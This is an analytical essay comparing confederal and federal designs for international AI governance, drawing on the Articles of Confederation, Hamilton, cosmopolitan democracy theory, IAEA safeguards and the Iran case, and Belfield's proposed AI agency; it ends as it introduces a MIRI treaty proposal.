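# Confederal and Federal Designs for International AI Governance

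## What confederal and federal mean, and why the difference matters for AI

International AI governance consists of the rules, agreements and institutions through which states try to manage artificial intelligence together. Most proposals for it concern the most capable systems, and they differ chiefly in how much power they would take from national governments. Some would leave that power with national regulators, who would agree on standards, test AI models jointly and share their findings. Others would set up a single international authority to write the rules and enforce them. Political theorists call the first kind of union confederal and the second federal. Both kinds long predate AI, and there is a long record of how they have fared.

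### What there is to regulate

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, answer medical questions, translate and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer by itself. A developer trains such a model by running a computation for weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. The computation adjusts a very large set of numbers, called the model's weights, which are stored in a file. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model, but nobody, including the developer, can tell from the weights everything the model can do, so they have to test it.

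A regulator could require tests before release, to learn whether the developer's model would help a novice make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and whether it stays under the control of the people running it. It could require the developer to report incidents, such as a theft of the weights or a model that acted against its instructions. It could also limit training, for example by requiring a permit for any training run above a set amount of computing power. Some of these requirements are harder to enforce than others. The regulator needs access to the model for tests, and it relies largely on the company's honesty for incident reports. To enforce a limit on training, it must know what happens inside data centres, including any that the owner has not declared.

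One country cannot govern AI alone. A company can sell access to its model over the internet to people in countries whose regulators have never examined it. If the developer publishes the weights, copies spread and nobody can recall them. If someone used a model to engineer a pathogen or attack banking software, the harm would not stop at the border of the country that had licensed the model. Most of the leading developers are in the United States and China. A regulator in Brazil can forbid the sale of a model in Brazil, but it cannot send inspectors into a data centre in Texas or Guizhou. The American and Chinese governments each have the power to restrain their own developers, whatever their laws now require, but each has reason to fear that doing so would give the other the lead. States that want common rules must therefore bind themselves to one another, which they can do in more than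 one way.

### A scale of unions

The loosest arrangement is the ordinary intergovernmental organisation. States create it by treaty for a stated purpose, such as carrying each other's mail, and send delegates to its meetings. A new obligation usually binds only the members that accept it. A confederation is a closer union, whose members hand some matters to a standing common body and promise to carry out its decisions. They keep final authority, apply the decisions through their own law and may leave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as typical features a legal right to leave, a centre with only delegated powers, and a member veto on many issues. In a federation, the common authority can bind a member without that member's consent and can act directly on people and companies by taxing them, inspecting them or taking them to court.

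Theorists disagree about how to distinguish leagues, confederations and federations. The political theorist Jean Cohen, in *Federation*, describes the textbook confederation as little more than a treaty organisation, with unanimous decisions, no direct effect inside the member states and exit more or less at will. Daniel Elazar, in *Three Federal-type Solutions in Dealing with Multi-ethnicity*, holds that a confederation must join its members permanently, though for limited purposes, which excludes leagues that are not perpetual. Cohen also argues for a form between confederation and federal state, a union whose founding treaty serves as its constitution. Its members remain states, but its law takes direct effect within them and it may intervene to enforce that law, only in the areas they have assigned to it. With so many intermediate forms, it is better to think of a scale than of two categories,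 and to expect that a single body may be at quite different points on it for making rules and for enforcing them.

Suppose tests show that a new model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. Under a federal design, the common authority orders the developer to withhold the model and punishes it if it refuses, even if the developer's own government objects. Under a confederal design, the other members take the evidence to the regulator in the developer's home country, which has promised them to act and has the legal power to do so. If the regulator acts, the developer faces the same order. If it does not, the other members' dispute is with that country's government rather than with the developer.

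### Congress asks for money

The United States went through a dispute of this sort in its first years. Its first constitution, in force from 1781 to 1789, joined thirteen states in a "league of friendship" (National Archives, *Articles of Confederation*). Congress could declare war and borrow money, but it could not tax. Instead, it sent each state a demand, called a requisition, for a share of the money it needed, in proportion to the value of the state's land. The state legislatures were supposed to levy the taxes and send in the proceeds. Requisitions were legally binding, since every state had promised to "abide by the determinations" of Congress, but the Articles specified no consequence for a state that broke the promise.

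Financial History (2017) estimates that the states paid roughly 50 per cent of what they owed Congress in 1781 and 1782, while the war was still on. They paid a smaller share afterwards. A 1786 circular to the state governors, reproduced by Documenting the American South, shows that Congress had called for $11,977,062 since September 1782 and that $8,523,252 was still unpaid at the end of June 1786. The states had therefore paid about 29 per cent. However, the total seems to include a new call from August 1786, which no state had yet had time to meet; without it, the share is about 42 per cent. Over two and a half years, the government had only $39,032 in coin left for its other debts after meeting its own running costs.

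The new call fared worst. Johnson (2005), in *The Rise of the Righteous Anger*, reports that Congress demanded $3,800,000 and collected $663. Some states ignored the demand, others sent it back for amendment, and New Jersey rejected it outright, arguing that it already paid enough through the import duties of New York and Philadelphia. Poverty does not fully explain this response. According to Dougherty (2000), in *The History of State Compliance*, by the end of the war the states had become less willing to hand over money even though they were better able to raise it.

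Members of Congress saw the defect early and tried two remedies. The first was to bypass the states with a five per cent duty on imports, payable to Congress. It needed every state's consent, and Rhode Island's refusal was enough to defeat it (Ruppert, 2015, *Coercive Powers Amendment*). The second was to use force against the states. In October 1780 the New York Assembly proposed that Congress send the army into any state that failed to meet its obligations. The following March a committee of three drafted a similar amendment. The draft is largely in the handwriting of James Madison, the future president, according to *Amendment to Give Congress Coercive Power over the States and Their Citizens* (Center for the Study of the American Constitution, 2024). It would have let Congress use land and sea forces against a defaulting state, seize its citizens' ships and goods, and stop its trade.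 Madison thought two or three armed vessels would be enough. A larger committee, with a member from each state, replaced the draft with a much milder one, which also failed.

### Hamilton's argument

Alexander Hamilton turned this experience into a general argument in *The Insufficiency of the Present Confederation to Preserve the Union*, better known as Federalist No. 15, which appeared in December 1787 as part of a newspaper campaign for the new federal constitution. He argued that a law without a penalty for disobedience is only advice, and that only courts or armies can impose penalties. Courts can deal with individual people, but only an army can enforce a court's judgment against a whole state. A union that gives orders to its member states, and not to the people in them, must therefore respond to a breach by either going to war or letting the matter drop. Hamilton concluded that the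 fault lay in the principle of making laws for states "in their corporate or collective capacities", and that repairing the details would not cure it.

Hamilton gave several reasons why members may not comply with a union's decisions, even though the union serves them all. People behave worse in a group than alone because they share the blame. Those who hold power resent any check on it. Each state will judge every measure by its own interest, with little knowledge of what the whole union needs, so an important decision requires the separate agreement of all thirteen states. Default also spreads. Once some states had fallen behind, the rest asked why they should carry more than their share, and one after another they withdrew their support.

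Hamilton concedes in the essay that there is nothing absurd in a league between independent nations, provided that the treaty fixes every detail of time, place and quantity and leaves "nothing to future discretion". Such treaties held for as long as the parties found it convenient. But he thought a common body could not work if it kept making new decisions and relied on its members to carry them out. Rules for frontier AI seem bound to require new decisions, because nobody can write into a treaty today the tests that a model will need in three years.

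Hamilton was arguing for ratification of the Constitution, and his argument has gaps. States can penalize a breach without courts or armies by shutting the violator out of their markets or refusing it credit and technology. Madison's own draft relied on stopping trade, although it would have used warships to do so. A confederal rule can also bind individuals and companies if each member writes it into its own law, because the member's own courts can then enforce it. This works only if the member wants to enforce the rule. Hamilton predicted that members mostly would not, which may be right for taxes and wrong for something else.

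Even for taxes it was only partly right. A common defence is a public good, meaning that it protects states whether or not they pay for it. *Collective Action and the Provision of Public Goods* (Dougherty 2000) sets out a theory under which typically one state or none should have contributed. Yet the states contributed "sizeable resources", which *Defending the Articles of Confederation* (Dougherty 2001) calls a fundamental mystery of the period. So a union without sanctions can get some contributions from its members. How useful partial compliance is depends on the task. Half the money for an army still buys soldiers, but a ban on some dangerous kind of AI training may achieve very little if only half the developers observe it.

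### Five questions

Asking the same questions about each union makes it easier to compare cases as different as this one and a network of AI regulators. We wrote the five questions below for this comparison and did not take them from any treaty or theorist.

1. Who makes the rules?
2. Who inspects?
3. Who decides that a member has broken them?
4. Who imposes the cost?
5. Can a member leave?

Under the Articles of Confederation, Congress made the rules, and each state had one vote. Nine of the thirteen states had to approve war, treaties and money bills, while most other business needed a simple majority. A state could therefore be bound by a decision it had voted against, which is a federal trait in a document known for being confederal. Only amendments to the Articles required every state legislature to agree.

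Nobody inspected whether members complied. This hardly mattered for money, because the treasury could count the payments and knew who had sent them. Inspection matters much more for AI, because a secret training run doesn't show up as a missing payment in anyone's accounts.

The Articles of Confederation set out a detailed procedure for disputes between states. If the two states could not agree on judges, Congress named three people from every state, the parties took turns striking names until thirteen were left, and seven to nine of these were drawn by lot to form the court. Its judgment was final. But no tribunal existed for cases in which a state failed in its duty to Congress, and in practice each state judged its own case, as New Jersey did.

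Nobody imposed a penalty either. The amendment of 1781 was an attempt to provide for one, and the larger committee's reluctance is easy to understand. Hamilton pointed out in 1782, in a passage Ruppert quotes, that a fight over enforcement would usually set one group of states against another, rather than the union against one stubborn member.

The Articles of Confederation declared the union "perpetual" and provided no way to leave, so they lacked one of the typical features of a confederation. A state that stopped paying did not need to leave, because it kept its seat and its vote anyway.

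### Confederations that lasted

The Articles of Confederation are only one case, too few to establish a general rule about confederations. Elazar writes that confederal unions were the dominant form of federalism from the sixth century BCE to the eighteenth century CE, and some lasted a long time. According to his *The Hellenic-Ionian Leagues*, the second Achaean League, a union of Greek cities, lasted from 281–280 BCE until 146 BCE, more than 130 years, compared with eight for the Articles. The League is an imperfect example, because it had an assembly open to all male citizens over thirty, which brought it close to a federation, and after 222 BCE it survived under Macedonian overlordship.

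More recent unions suggest that states find it easier to share single tasks than a whole government. The islands of the British West Indies tried a full federation, which failed, but they kept a common university, supreme court and monetary system. Senegal and Gambia transferred substantial powers to a joint government in one step, at least on paper, and dissolved their confederation in 1989. Elazar suggested that confederation had become workable again because states used limited agreements, each on a specific function, instead of one comprehensive constitution, but thought it too early to predict whether the new unions would succeed. Joint testing of AI models is clearly a specific function. However, the newer unions mostly serve prosperity, while the older ones served military security, and an agreement between two rival powers to hold back a technology that both think decisive looks more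 like the older kind.

The question is whether national AI regulators that coordinate, test models together and share what they learn could do the work that others propose for a single international AI authority. That work is to set standards for frontier models, monitor whether developers comply, establish when one has not, and ensure that developers lose more than they gain by violating the standards. Supporters of a single authority often model it on the international nuclear inspectorate. Proponents of cosmopolitan democracy, a theory from the 1990s, want binding rules above the state but reject a world government. States already use arrangements that fall between those proposals and plain cooperation to govern banks, aircraft and personal data, and they have made the first such arrangements for AI. Which parts of the work can these arrangements do, and does any part require an authority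 above the states?

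## Cosmopolitan democracy: global rules without a world government

In 1795, eight years after Hamilton's essay, the Prussian philosopher Immanuel Kant considered a similar choice for the whole world. Kant thought that reason demanded a world republic, but he settled for a voluntary league of free states with no coercive power, which he called a "negative surrogate". Koenig-Archibugi (2024), in *The Universal Republic*, suggests that Kant did so because states did not want a world republic and because he feared that it would become a "soulless despotism" and eventually fall into anarchy.

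Cosmopolitan democracy would go further than Kant's league of states without creating his world republic. The political theorists David Held and Daniele Archibugi developed the idea in the early 1990s, when elected government was spreading to many countries but relations between countries had changed little. Their 2011 article *Cosmopolitan Democracy* defines it as an attempt to create democratic governance at several levels, including the global one. Citizens would take part in world politics "parallel to and independently from the governments of their own states". There would also be more law above the states than there is now, and stronger courts to apply it.

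### Who decides and who is affected

*Cosmopolitan Democracy and its Critics* (Archibugi, 2004) gives the standard example. In the mid-1990s, France's elected government followed the procedures of an old democracy in ordering nuclear weapons tests at Mururoa, an atoll in the South Pacific. The French public received whatever benefit the tests brought to national security, while the people of the South Pacific bore the risk of radiation and had no say. Archibugi remarks that the French would certainly have reacted differently to the same tests around Paris.

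The French example shows that a working democracy can make a decision that satisfies the people entitled to make it but harms others. Archibugi starts from the principle that everyone affected by a decision should be able to take part in making it, and argues that decisions made within national borders meet this standard less and less often. For example, five countries may share a lake, or workers in several countries may depend on the choices of one multinational company. Held calls such groups "overlapping communities of fate", and no national parliament represents them.

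Governments usually respond to such problems by setting up an intergovernmental organisation. Archibugi does not think this solves the problem, because the officials who run these organisations tend to favour the interests of states over those of the people affected. Even if every member government is elected, this does not help much. Each government speaks for its whole country abroad, so a minority that disagrees with it has no other way to be heard there.

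Archibugi also doesn't expect the problem to disappear once every state is a democracy, because voters can be careless about foreigners. According to Thucydides, the citizens of Athens voted enthusiastically to invade Sicily without knowing where it was or how big it was. Archibugi grants that democratic institutions make governments more cautious about wars that endanger their own citizens, but voters have much less reason to object to a harm that falls entirely on other people.

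### Five levels without a top

Archibugi's alternative has five levels of governance: local, state, interstate, regional and global. At the local level, towns on both sides of a border could run joint institutions for shared problems. States would remain important, and could show their cosmopolitanism by extending rights to immigrants and refugees. The interstate level consists of organisations such as the United Nations, whose members are governments. Regional bodies would handle problems that neighbouring states cannot manage separately. The European Union is one example, and Archibugi suggests creating another for the Great Lakes region of central Africa, where representatives of local communities would sit beside those of the states. The global level would deal with matters such as financial flows, the environment and human rights.

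Archibugi does not simply want more majority voting among states. In the UN General Assembly each state has one vote, so states that together have only 5 per cent of the world's population can form a majority. If votes were weighted by population, six large countries would together have a permanent majority. Under either rule governments cast the votes, and many of them were never elected.

The levels have different functions, and none ranks above the others. In a hierarchy, the top level would have the final word on every dispute and would therefore be sovereign. Archibugi wants to give up the idea of sovereignty, within states as well as between them, because he thinks everyone who holds power in a democracy should have to justify its use. He would replace it with constitutionalism, in which written rules allocate powers among the levels and courts have an explicit mandate to settle conflicts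 over them. He concedes that weak states still need the formal claim of sovereignty as protection against strong ones, so they would be unwise to surrender it before the replacement works.

### Settling disputes without a sovereign

Archibugi describes the resulting order as one of "voluntary and revocable alliances" between governmental institutions and others beyond governments. The members would share the means of coercion, using them only as a last resort and under the control of judges. There would be no world army; states would keep their own forces, and a court would have authority over whether and how members could use them together.

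Cosmopolitan democracy therefore relies heavily on courts. The International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between states, can hear a dispute only if both sides accept its jurisdiction, which they rarely do when the matter is important. Archibugi and Held point out that the Vietnam War and the invasions of Hungary and Czechoslovakia never came before it. They want its jurisdiction to be compulsory, so that a state could not avoid a case by refusing to appear. Each state can accept this obligation on its own, without a new treaty, and sixty-six had done so by 2011.

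The court would still have no way to enforce its judgments. Archibugi and Held think that an authoritative public ruling against a state would matter anyway, because it would damage the government's reputation at home and abroad. They also point to the World Trade Organization, which can authorise a country to retaliate in trade against one that has broken the rules. Archibugi adds that courts often existed before parliaments did, and that some of them helped to establish common rules although they could not enforce them.

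The record of the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for war crimes and similar offences, is less encouraging. Archibugi and Held call it the most significant institutional innovation since the Cold War, but they report that in its first years it acted mostly against Africans, and mostly against rebels whom their own governments had denounced. It held nobody responsible for crimes by the occupying forces in Afghanistan and Iraq. A court that depends on states to enforce its decisions will find it easiest to pursue people whom no powerful state protects.

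The remaining institution is a world parliament. Archibugi, in *Cosmopolitan Democracy*, a shorter restatement of the theory, describes plans for about 600 deputies. One of them, by Jeffrey Segall, would give one deputy to every state with fewer than a million inhabitants and about thirty to China. Each Chinese deputy would then represent more than 40 million people, so the plan is some way from giving every person an equal vote. Archibugi lists three ways to begin:

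- The international non-governmental organisations that the UN recognises could form an assembly.
- National parliaments could appoint the members, as they did for the European Parliament before its first direct election in 1979.
- A group of like-minded states could found the parliament by treaty and hope that others would join, as happened with the International Criminal Court.

At first the parliament would only deliberate on matters of worldwide concern, and it could suggest who should take part in deciding cross-border issues such as whaling.

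The theory covers some of the five questions in more detail than others. Governments would still make most of the rules, with advice from the assembly. Inspection receives little attention. Archibugi and Held mention bodies such as Amnesty International and the UN Human Rights Council, which report on how governments treat people, but methods that uncover the mistreatment of prisoners may not uncover a secret AI training run. Courts would decide on breaches, and this is the most developed part of the scheme. A state that broke the rules would face a damaged reputation, trade measures and, in extreme cases, force supplied by the members. Members could also leave, which weakens the courts, because a state that came to dislike a court could escape its "compulsory" jurisdiction by withdrawing from the whole arrangement.

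### Why "confederal" is only half right

Archibugi describes cosmopolitan democracy as "intermediate between the confederal model and the federalist one", though encyclopedia accounts sometimes call it a confederal model. The phrase comes from *The Architecture of Cosmopolitan Democracy*, a chapter of his 2008 book *The Global Commonwealth of Citizens*, and is quoted in Ulaş (2016), *Doing things by halves*. Cabrera's (2010) review of the book also describes a middle path between a confederation and a federal world government. In his restatement, Archibugi says that the model is close to world federalism but less inclined to give a central authority the means of coercion.

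Archibugi, Koenig-Archibugi and Marchetti (2011), in *Introduction*, describe pure types of a democratic confederation and a democratic federation, and say that cosmopolitan democracy combines elements of both. The table compares Archibugi's version of cosmopolitan democracy with the two types.

| Feature | Confederation | Cosmopolitan democracy | Federation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving | A member may leave when it chooses | A member may leave when it chooses | A member must follow constitutional rules and often needs federal consent |
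| Force | The union has none of its own | States keep their armies, and courts control common action | The federal level has its own means of coercion |
| Citizens | Only their governments represent them | They also have their own representatives in a world assembly | They elect federal institutions directly |
| Disputes over powers | Members decide unanimously or with one vote per state | Courts decide under a constitutional mandate | The federal level usually has the final say |

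The model is confederal in its approach to withdrawal and the use of force, but closer to a federation in its courts and in the direct link between citizens and global institutions. Archibugi and colleagues note that the world assembly fits neither type, because it would represent individuals independently of their governments but lack a federal parliament's control over the executive and the courts.

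Held's version is more federal than Archibugi's. According to Ulaş, Held would have states join by consent, but membership would then stop being voluntary as long as the system worked properly. States would lend a growing share of their forces to international authorities, or those authorities would recruit a permanent force of their own, and in the long run the states would disarm. Ulaş concludes that Held is proposing a world state under another name. On the evidence he gives, that description fits Held's proposal but not Archibugi's, which lets states keep their armies and the right to leave.

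### Realists, and Dahl on size

Realists, who explain international politics by force and interest, consider cosmopolitan democracy utopian. The Italian philosopher Danilo Zolo and others add that it would be harmful. They argue that powerful states, above all the United States, dominate international organisations, so strengthening those organisations would give these states more control over everyone else and make their wars easier to justify.

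Archibugi replies that Zolo attacks a world government that none of his opponents has defended. On feasibility, he accepts that interests drive politics but denies that they all favor the same outcome. Weaker states, social movements and some industries would gain from more open decisions. He adds that the realists' argument, applied consistently, would also rule out democracy within states. He does not think sovereignty restrains American power. In his view, governments have used sovereignty more to abuse their own citizens than to keep out stronger states.

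The reply shows that reform has potential supporters, though most of them are weak. It does not explain why the strongest states would submit to a court. By 2011, Archibugi and Held themselves reported that two decades of effort had produced "very modest results" and that most of the proposals had not been carried out.

Robert Dahl, a leading theorist of democracy, had a different objection: he doubted that any international organisation could be democratic. He predicted that the international system would stay "below any reasonable threshold of democracy". His doubt belongs to an old argument about the size of states. Rousseau held that liberty shrinks as the state grows, and Madison answered that a large republic resists factions better than a small one. Dahl based his objection on a list of criteria for democracy in a state, and international bodies do not meet them.

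Archibugi answers that these are the wrong criteria. He would ask whether a reform gives people more say over decisions now outside their control. He suspects that Dahl would support many of the same reforms and object only to calling them democracy. This concedes a good deal, because if the dispute is about a word, Archibugi is defending greater accountability, which political scientists such as Robert Keohane and Andrew Moravcsik already favour without demanding democracy above the state.

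Archibugi and colleagues summarise a study by Mathias Koenig-Archibugi of 126 transitions to democracy within states between 1945 and 2009. He tested the conditions that sceptics think a world democracy would lack, including a small or moderate population, economic development and relatively low inequality, and found that none had been necessary. This refutes the claim that democracy is impossible without those conditions. It is weaker evidence that the world as a whole could be democratic, because the world has almost six times as many people as India and lacks all of the conditions at once.

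Other critics object that there is no global people to govern itself. Archibugi agrees that it is too early to speak of one, and cites survey data in which only 15 per cent of respondents identified mainly with their world region or the world. But he argues that common institutions can create a people, as they did in the United States, where the colonists differed in religion and background.

### Objections from federalists

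Unlike the critics discussed so far, who think cosmopolitan democrats want too much, federalists think they want too little. Marchetti (2006), in *Global Governance or World Federalism?*, argues that proposals to reform global governance do not fully apply the principle of congruence, which holds that the people who make a decision should be the people who live with it. He proposes turning the UN into a federal system with a multilayered citizenship that excludes nobody. Marchetti (2012), in *Models of Global Democracy*, compares three models by whom they include in "the people" and again finds the federal model the most consistent with political participation.

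The difficulty of identifying stakeholders lends some support to his case. Archibugi and Held name shareholders, employees, consumers and the citizens of oil-producing countries as stakeholders of the oil industry, but they have no formula for weighing these groups against one another. They suggest that a world parliament could recommend who should take part, but a parliament that only advises cannot settle the matter if the groups disagree. Marchetti avoids the difficulty by including everyone. Terry Macdonald, who defends stakeholder democracy, replies that excluding people is legitimate unless they have actually demanded inclusion and been refused. That seems too lenient when people do not know they are at risk.

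Cosmopolitan democrats stop short of a federation mostly because they fear what a world authority with a monopoly of force might do. Montani (2010), in *Cosmopolitan democracy and federalism*, criticizes them for treating a world federation as something like an empire. A federation need not be one, since it can reserve most decisions for national and local governments. But it would have enough force to overrule them on the rest, and nobody could escape it by moving to another country.

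Ulaş argues that the intermediate position is less feasible than a world state. Both, he says, could begin only if people cared about one another across borders. But even in countries whose citizens feel strong solidarity, the state makes taxes compulsory, because people are sometimes selfish and want to be sure that others will pay too. Global institutions with no power to compel would therefore need more goodwill from their members than any national government relies on. As an example, Ulaş cites the promise that rich UN members made in 1970 to give 0.7 per cent of their national income in foreign aid each year, which very few have ever done. He also objects to relying on troops lent by states, because a powerful state that can refuse to lend them has a veto in practice, whatever the treaty provides.

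This is Hamilton's argument about requisitions, applied to aid. Ulaş finds some support in Archibugi's own book, where Archibugi concedes that the historical unions closest to the model did not last long in that form. They were confederations in transition to federations, like the American one.

Archibugi and Held have a partial answer, because they call their reforms "transitional steps" and say that they cannot deduce where the steps should end. For them, each reform has to be worth having by itself, and a court that settles some disputes is better than none. Ulaş's comparison also depends on his starting assumption. He agrees that neither model is feasible with people as they are today, so he has not shown that a government choosing now should work towards a world state. His argument is strongest against schemes that ask members for large and repeated sacrifices, and weaker against common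 rules that members find easy to keep, such as a shared format for reporting accidents.

Koenig-Archibugi makes the most recent and most empirical case for a world state. He defends a "universal republic", a federal and democratic state open to every population that wants to join and chooses its representatives in free elections. It would need the power to make and enforce binding rules and to raise taxes, but most decisions would stay with national and lower governments. To judge whether its democracy would last, he models statistically how long democratic institutions have survived in most countries over 120 years, using economic, geographical, cultural and social data. He then uses the models to predict how long democracy would survive in a hypothetical country with the characteristics of the whole world. He concludes that the republic is viable and achievable enough to deserve serious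 debate, but does not estimate how likely it is.

The method is more disciplined than the usual exchange of intuitions, and other researchers can change the assumptions and rerun the calculation. However, every country in the data had neighbours, so its citizens could flee abroad and other democracies could put pressure on its rulers. Under a world state there would be no other countries. This is the most important difference between a world state and the countries in the data, and the data cannot show its effect. Koenig-Archibugi's observation about present institutions is harder to dismiss. Some authority above states and some democratic procedures already exist, but mostly in different institutions. The Security Council, for example, can bind states, but each of its five permanent members can veto its resolutions.

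### What follows for networks of regulators

Critics also fear that governance above the state means rule by technocrats, who take decisions out of the reach of voters, an objection that applies directly to AI regulators. Some governments may want this. The political scientist Klaus Dieter Wolf describes a strategy of "de-democratization by internationalization", in which a government that expects opposition at home agrees to a policy abroad and then tells its parliament that the country is bound. Michael Zürn calls the usual arrangement, in which only governments represent their societies in the negotiations, "executive multilateralism". Governments therefore know far more than anyone else about what was on offer and what they gave away.

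Archibugi shares the worry but does not think that staying out of common institutions protects anyone. Norway has twice voted against joining the European Union, and he argues that its autonomy is now more at risk than Finland's because Finland has a voice in decisions that affect them both. He proposes opening the common institutions to public control. Keohane and others hold that such institutions can also benefit democracy at home by limiting the power of special interests and protecting individual rights. For instance, a national AI regulator might resist its country's largest developer more easily if it could point to a standard shared with other regulators.

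Held, Archibugi and their critics do not discuss AI regulators in these works, so what follows is an inference from the theory. Suppose that the testing bodies of five countries jointly set a limit on how much help a model may give with a cyberattack. They find that a new model stays just below the limit and raise no objection to its release. Criminals in a sixth country then use the model to empty bank accounts in a seventh. The account holders had no part in setting the limit and could not have voted against anyone who did. Their position would be the same even if all five governments were elected and all their officials competent, just as the quality of French democracy did not change the position of the people near Mururoa.

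By the standard of cosmopolitan democracy, coordination among officials is not enough, however well it works. A single international AI authority run by government delegates would be another intergovernmental organisation and would fail for the same reason. It might even do worse, since its decisions would bind more people and be harder for a dissatisfied country to ignore. The theory therefore supports opening up whichever body does the work, but it does not favour a single authority over a network.

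Regulators could open up the network by publishing the limits they use and their reasons for them, holding hearings for people from countries outside the network, or answering to a committee of members from several national parliaments. None of these steps requires a world parliament, and a network could take them before it had any power to enforce its decisions. But a detailed report on how a model helps to build a weapon is itself dangerous, so regulators would have to keep part of the evidence secret. The public could debate how much risk is acceptable but would have to trust someone else's estimate of how large the risk is.

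## An international AI agency on the nuclear model

An AI authority would have to inspect work that developers and governments want to keep secret, and convince everyone else that its findings are true. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, does this for nuclear material, and many proposals for a single AI authority take it as their model. The comparison can mislead because the IAEA is good at finding out what states are doing but has very little power to stop them.

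### From declaration to finding

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire any. They also agreed to safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency that they were not diverting nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to bombs. The treaty did not require safeguards in the five states that already had nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China.

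A state first declares what nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors then check the declaration. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, describes how they compare a facility's design and operating records with what they see on site. Inspectors also use cameras and seals, and return regularly to collect the recordings and check for broken seals. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards explained*, the agency combines the results each year with everything else it knows about the state and draws a conclusion.

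According to UNIDIR (2020), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, the IAEA must verify that a state's declaration is complete as well as correct. Completeness is much harder to verify, because inspectors can count the material in a declared store but have no record of a secret one. Many states have therefore signed an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The IAEA reports that 137 states had both a full safeguards agreement and the Protocol in 2024. It concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of them, but could confirm this only for declared material in another 61. The IAEA carried out more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities that year, according to DevelopmentAid's *IAEA confirms safeguards in place for 190 States in 2024* (2025).

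According to *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, inspectors who find a breach report it to the director general, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states. The Board decides by vote, so the accused state cannot block a formal finding. After a finding, the Board calls on the state to correct the breach and reports the case to the UN Security Council. The agency can withdraw its own technical help and suspend the state's membership rights, but it cannot fine the state, stop its trade or send troops. Only the Security Council can order such measures against an unwilling state, and each of its five permanent members has a veto. These are the same five states that the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons.

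### Where the chain broke in Iran

The Vienna research centre VCDNP (2022) counts six cases of non-compliance in the IAEA's history up to that year. Iran's is the most instructive, because the process for handling non-compliance worked fairly well the first time and badly the second.

In the early 2000s, inspectors, helped by intelligence from member states, established that Iran had been enriching uranium without declaring it. The Board found Iran in breach in 2005. From 2006, the Security Council imposed several rounds of sanctions, and no permanent member vetoed them. The Council agreed to lift most of them after Iran accepted limits on its programme in 2015.

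The second round began with uranium particles that Iran had not accounted for. After years of consultations, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said Iran had offered no "technically credible explanations" for them, according to Global Issues' *Monitoring Iran and promoting peaceful nuclear use* (2025). The Board asked for a full assessment, which the agency delivered in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in breach. The next day Israel, which has never joined the treaty, began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States joined nine days later.

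By November 2025 inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities, Grossi told the Board (IAEA 2025), but a year later they had not returned to the bombed ones. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports that Western governments were then accusing Iran of "stonewalling". Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while it faces military threats, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). The agency aims to detect within one month if a state diverts a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium, roughly enough for a bomb, but it had been without access to these sites for seventeen months.

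The inspectors and the Board did their jobs, but the process broke down after the finding, when two governments decided the penalty themselves. The inspectors then lost track of the material they were supposed to monitor.

Under the Security Council's 2015 resolution on the Iran nuclear deal, the old sanctions would return thirty days after a party to the deal reported a serious breach, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore veto continued relief from the sanctions, but not their return. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025 and the sanctions came back in September, although Russia and China refused to recognise them. An AI treaty could copy this procedure, but it would still depend on states to apply the penalties.

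### Belfield's four institutions

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, developed one of the fullest versions of the nuclear model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) proposes four institutions that would support one another, the second of which is the international agency.

The first is national regulation. Each government would count the computing operations (FLOP) in a training run and supervise runs above a threshold, currently about 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Developers would notify the regulator before starting such a run. Later they might have to show that the run was acceptably safe, as the builders of a nuclear power plant must, and they might eventually need permission. They would also have to protect the model's weights from theft and admit auditors to their data centres. The regulator could test the finished model and refuse its release.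 Belfield's proposal relied partly on an American executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, so national regulation has a weaker basis now than when he wrote.

The second institution is an International AI Agency. It would write common standards, monitor whether members keep them and help poorer countries to benefit from AI. It could start by checking whether companies had published the safety documents they had promised. It would inspect data centres last, and only the largest ones. Belfield expects progress to be slow. The nuclear agency took thirteen years from its founding to agree its model for inspections, and in the 1990s the American drug industry lobbied against a verification scheme for the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets.

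The third, a Secure Chips Agreement, would help enforce the agency's judgments. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids its parties to export nuclear material and processing equipment to states that have not accepted safeguards. Similarly, members of the chip agreement would not sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to countries that did not meet the agency's standards. Belfield points out that many steps in making these chips involve only one to three companies, whereas each item on the nuclear exporters' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Chips also go out of date quickly, so stockpiling them before breaking the rules would not help a country for long.

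This penalty avoids Hamilton's choice between going to war and doing nothing, but it works best against importers. The key companies in the supply chain are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and no country seems likely to cut off the United States. Belfield doubts that American allies could withhold their part of the supply chain, because those in East Asia depend on the United States for defence.

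The fourth institution is a joint project to build frontier models, led by the United States and including its allies and the main Western companies. Belfield compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allied countries share costs and receive access in proportion. He ranks it against a private project and a purely national one on seven criteria. It comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgments. His ranking of the allied project as the least adversarial of the three is doubtful, because he rejects a joint project with China as neither feasible nor desirable. He also expects China to stay outside the agency, which would leave one of the two leading AI powers uninspected.

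### A treaty to halt frontier training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation, wants a halt to AI development instead of supervised progress. It expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) provides the full text of a treaty for the halt, which might last for decades, with commentary and precedents.

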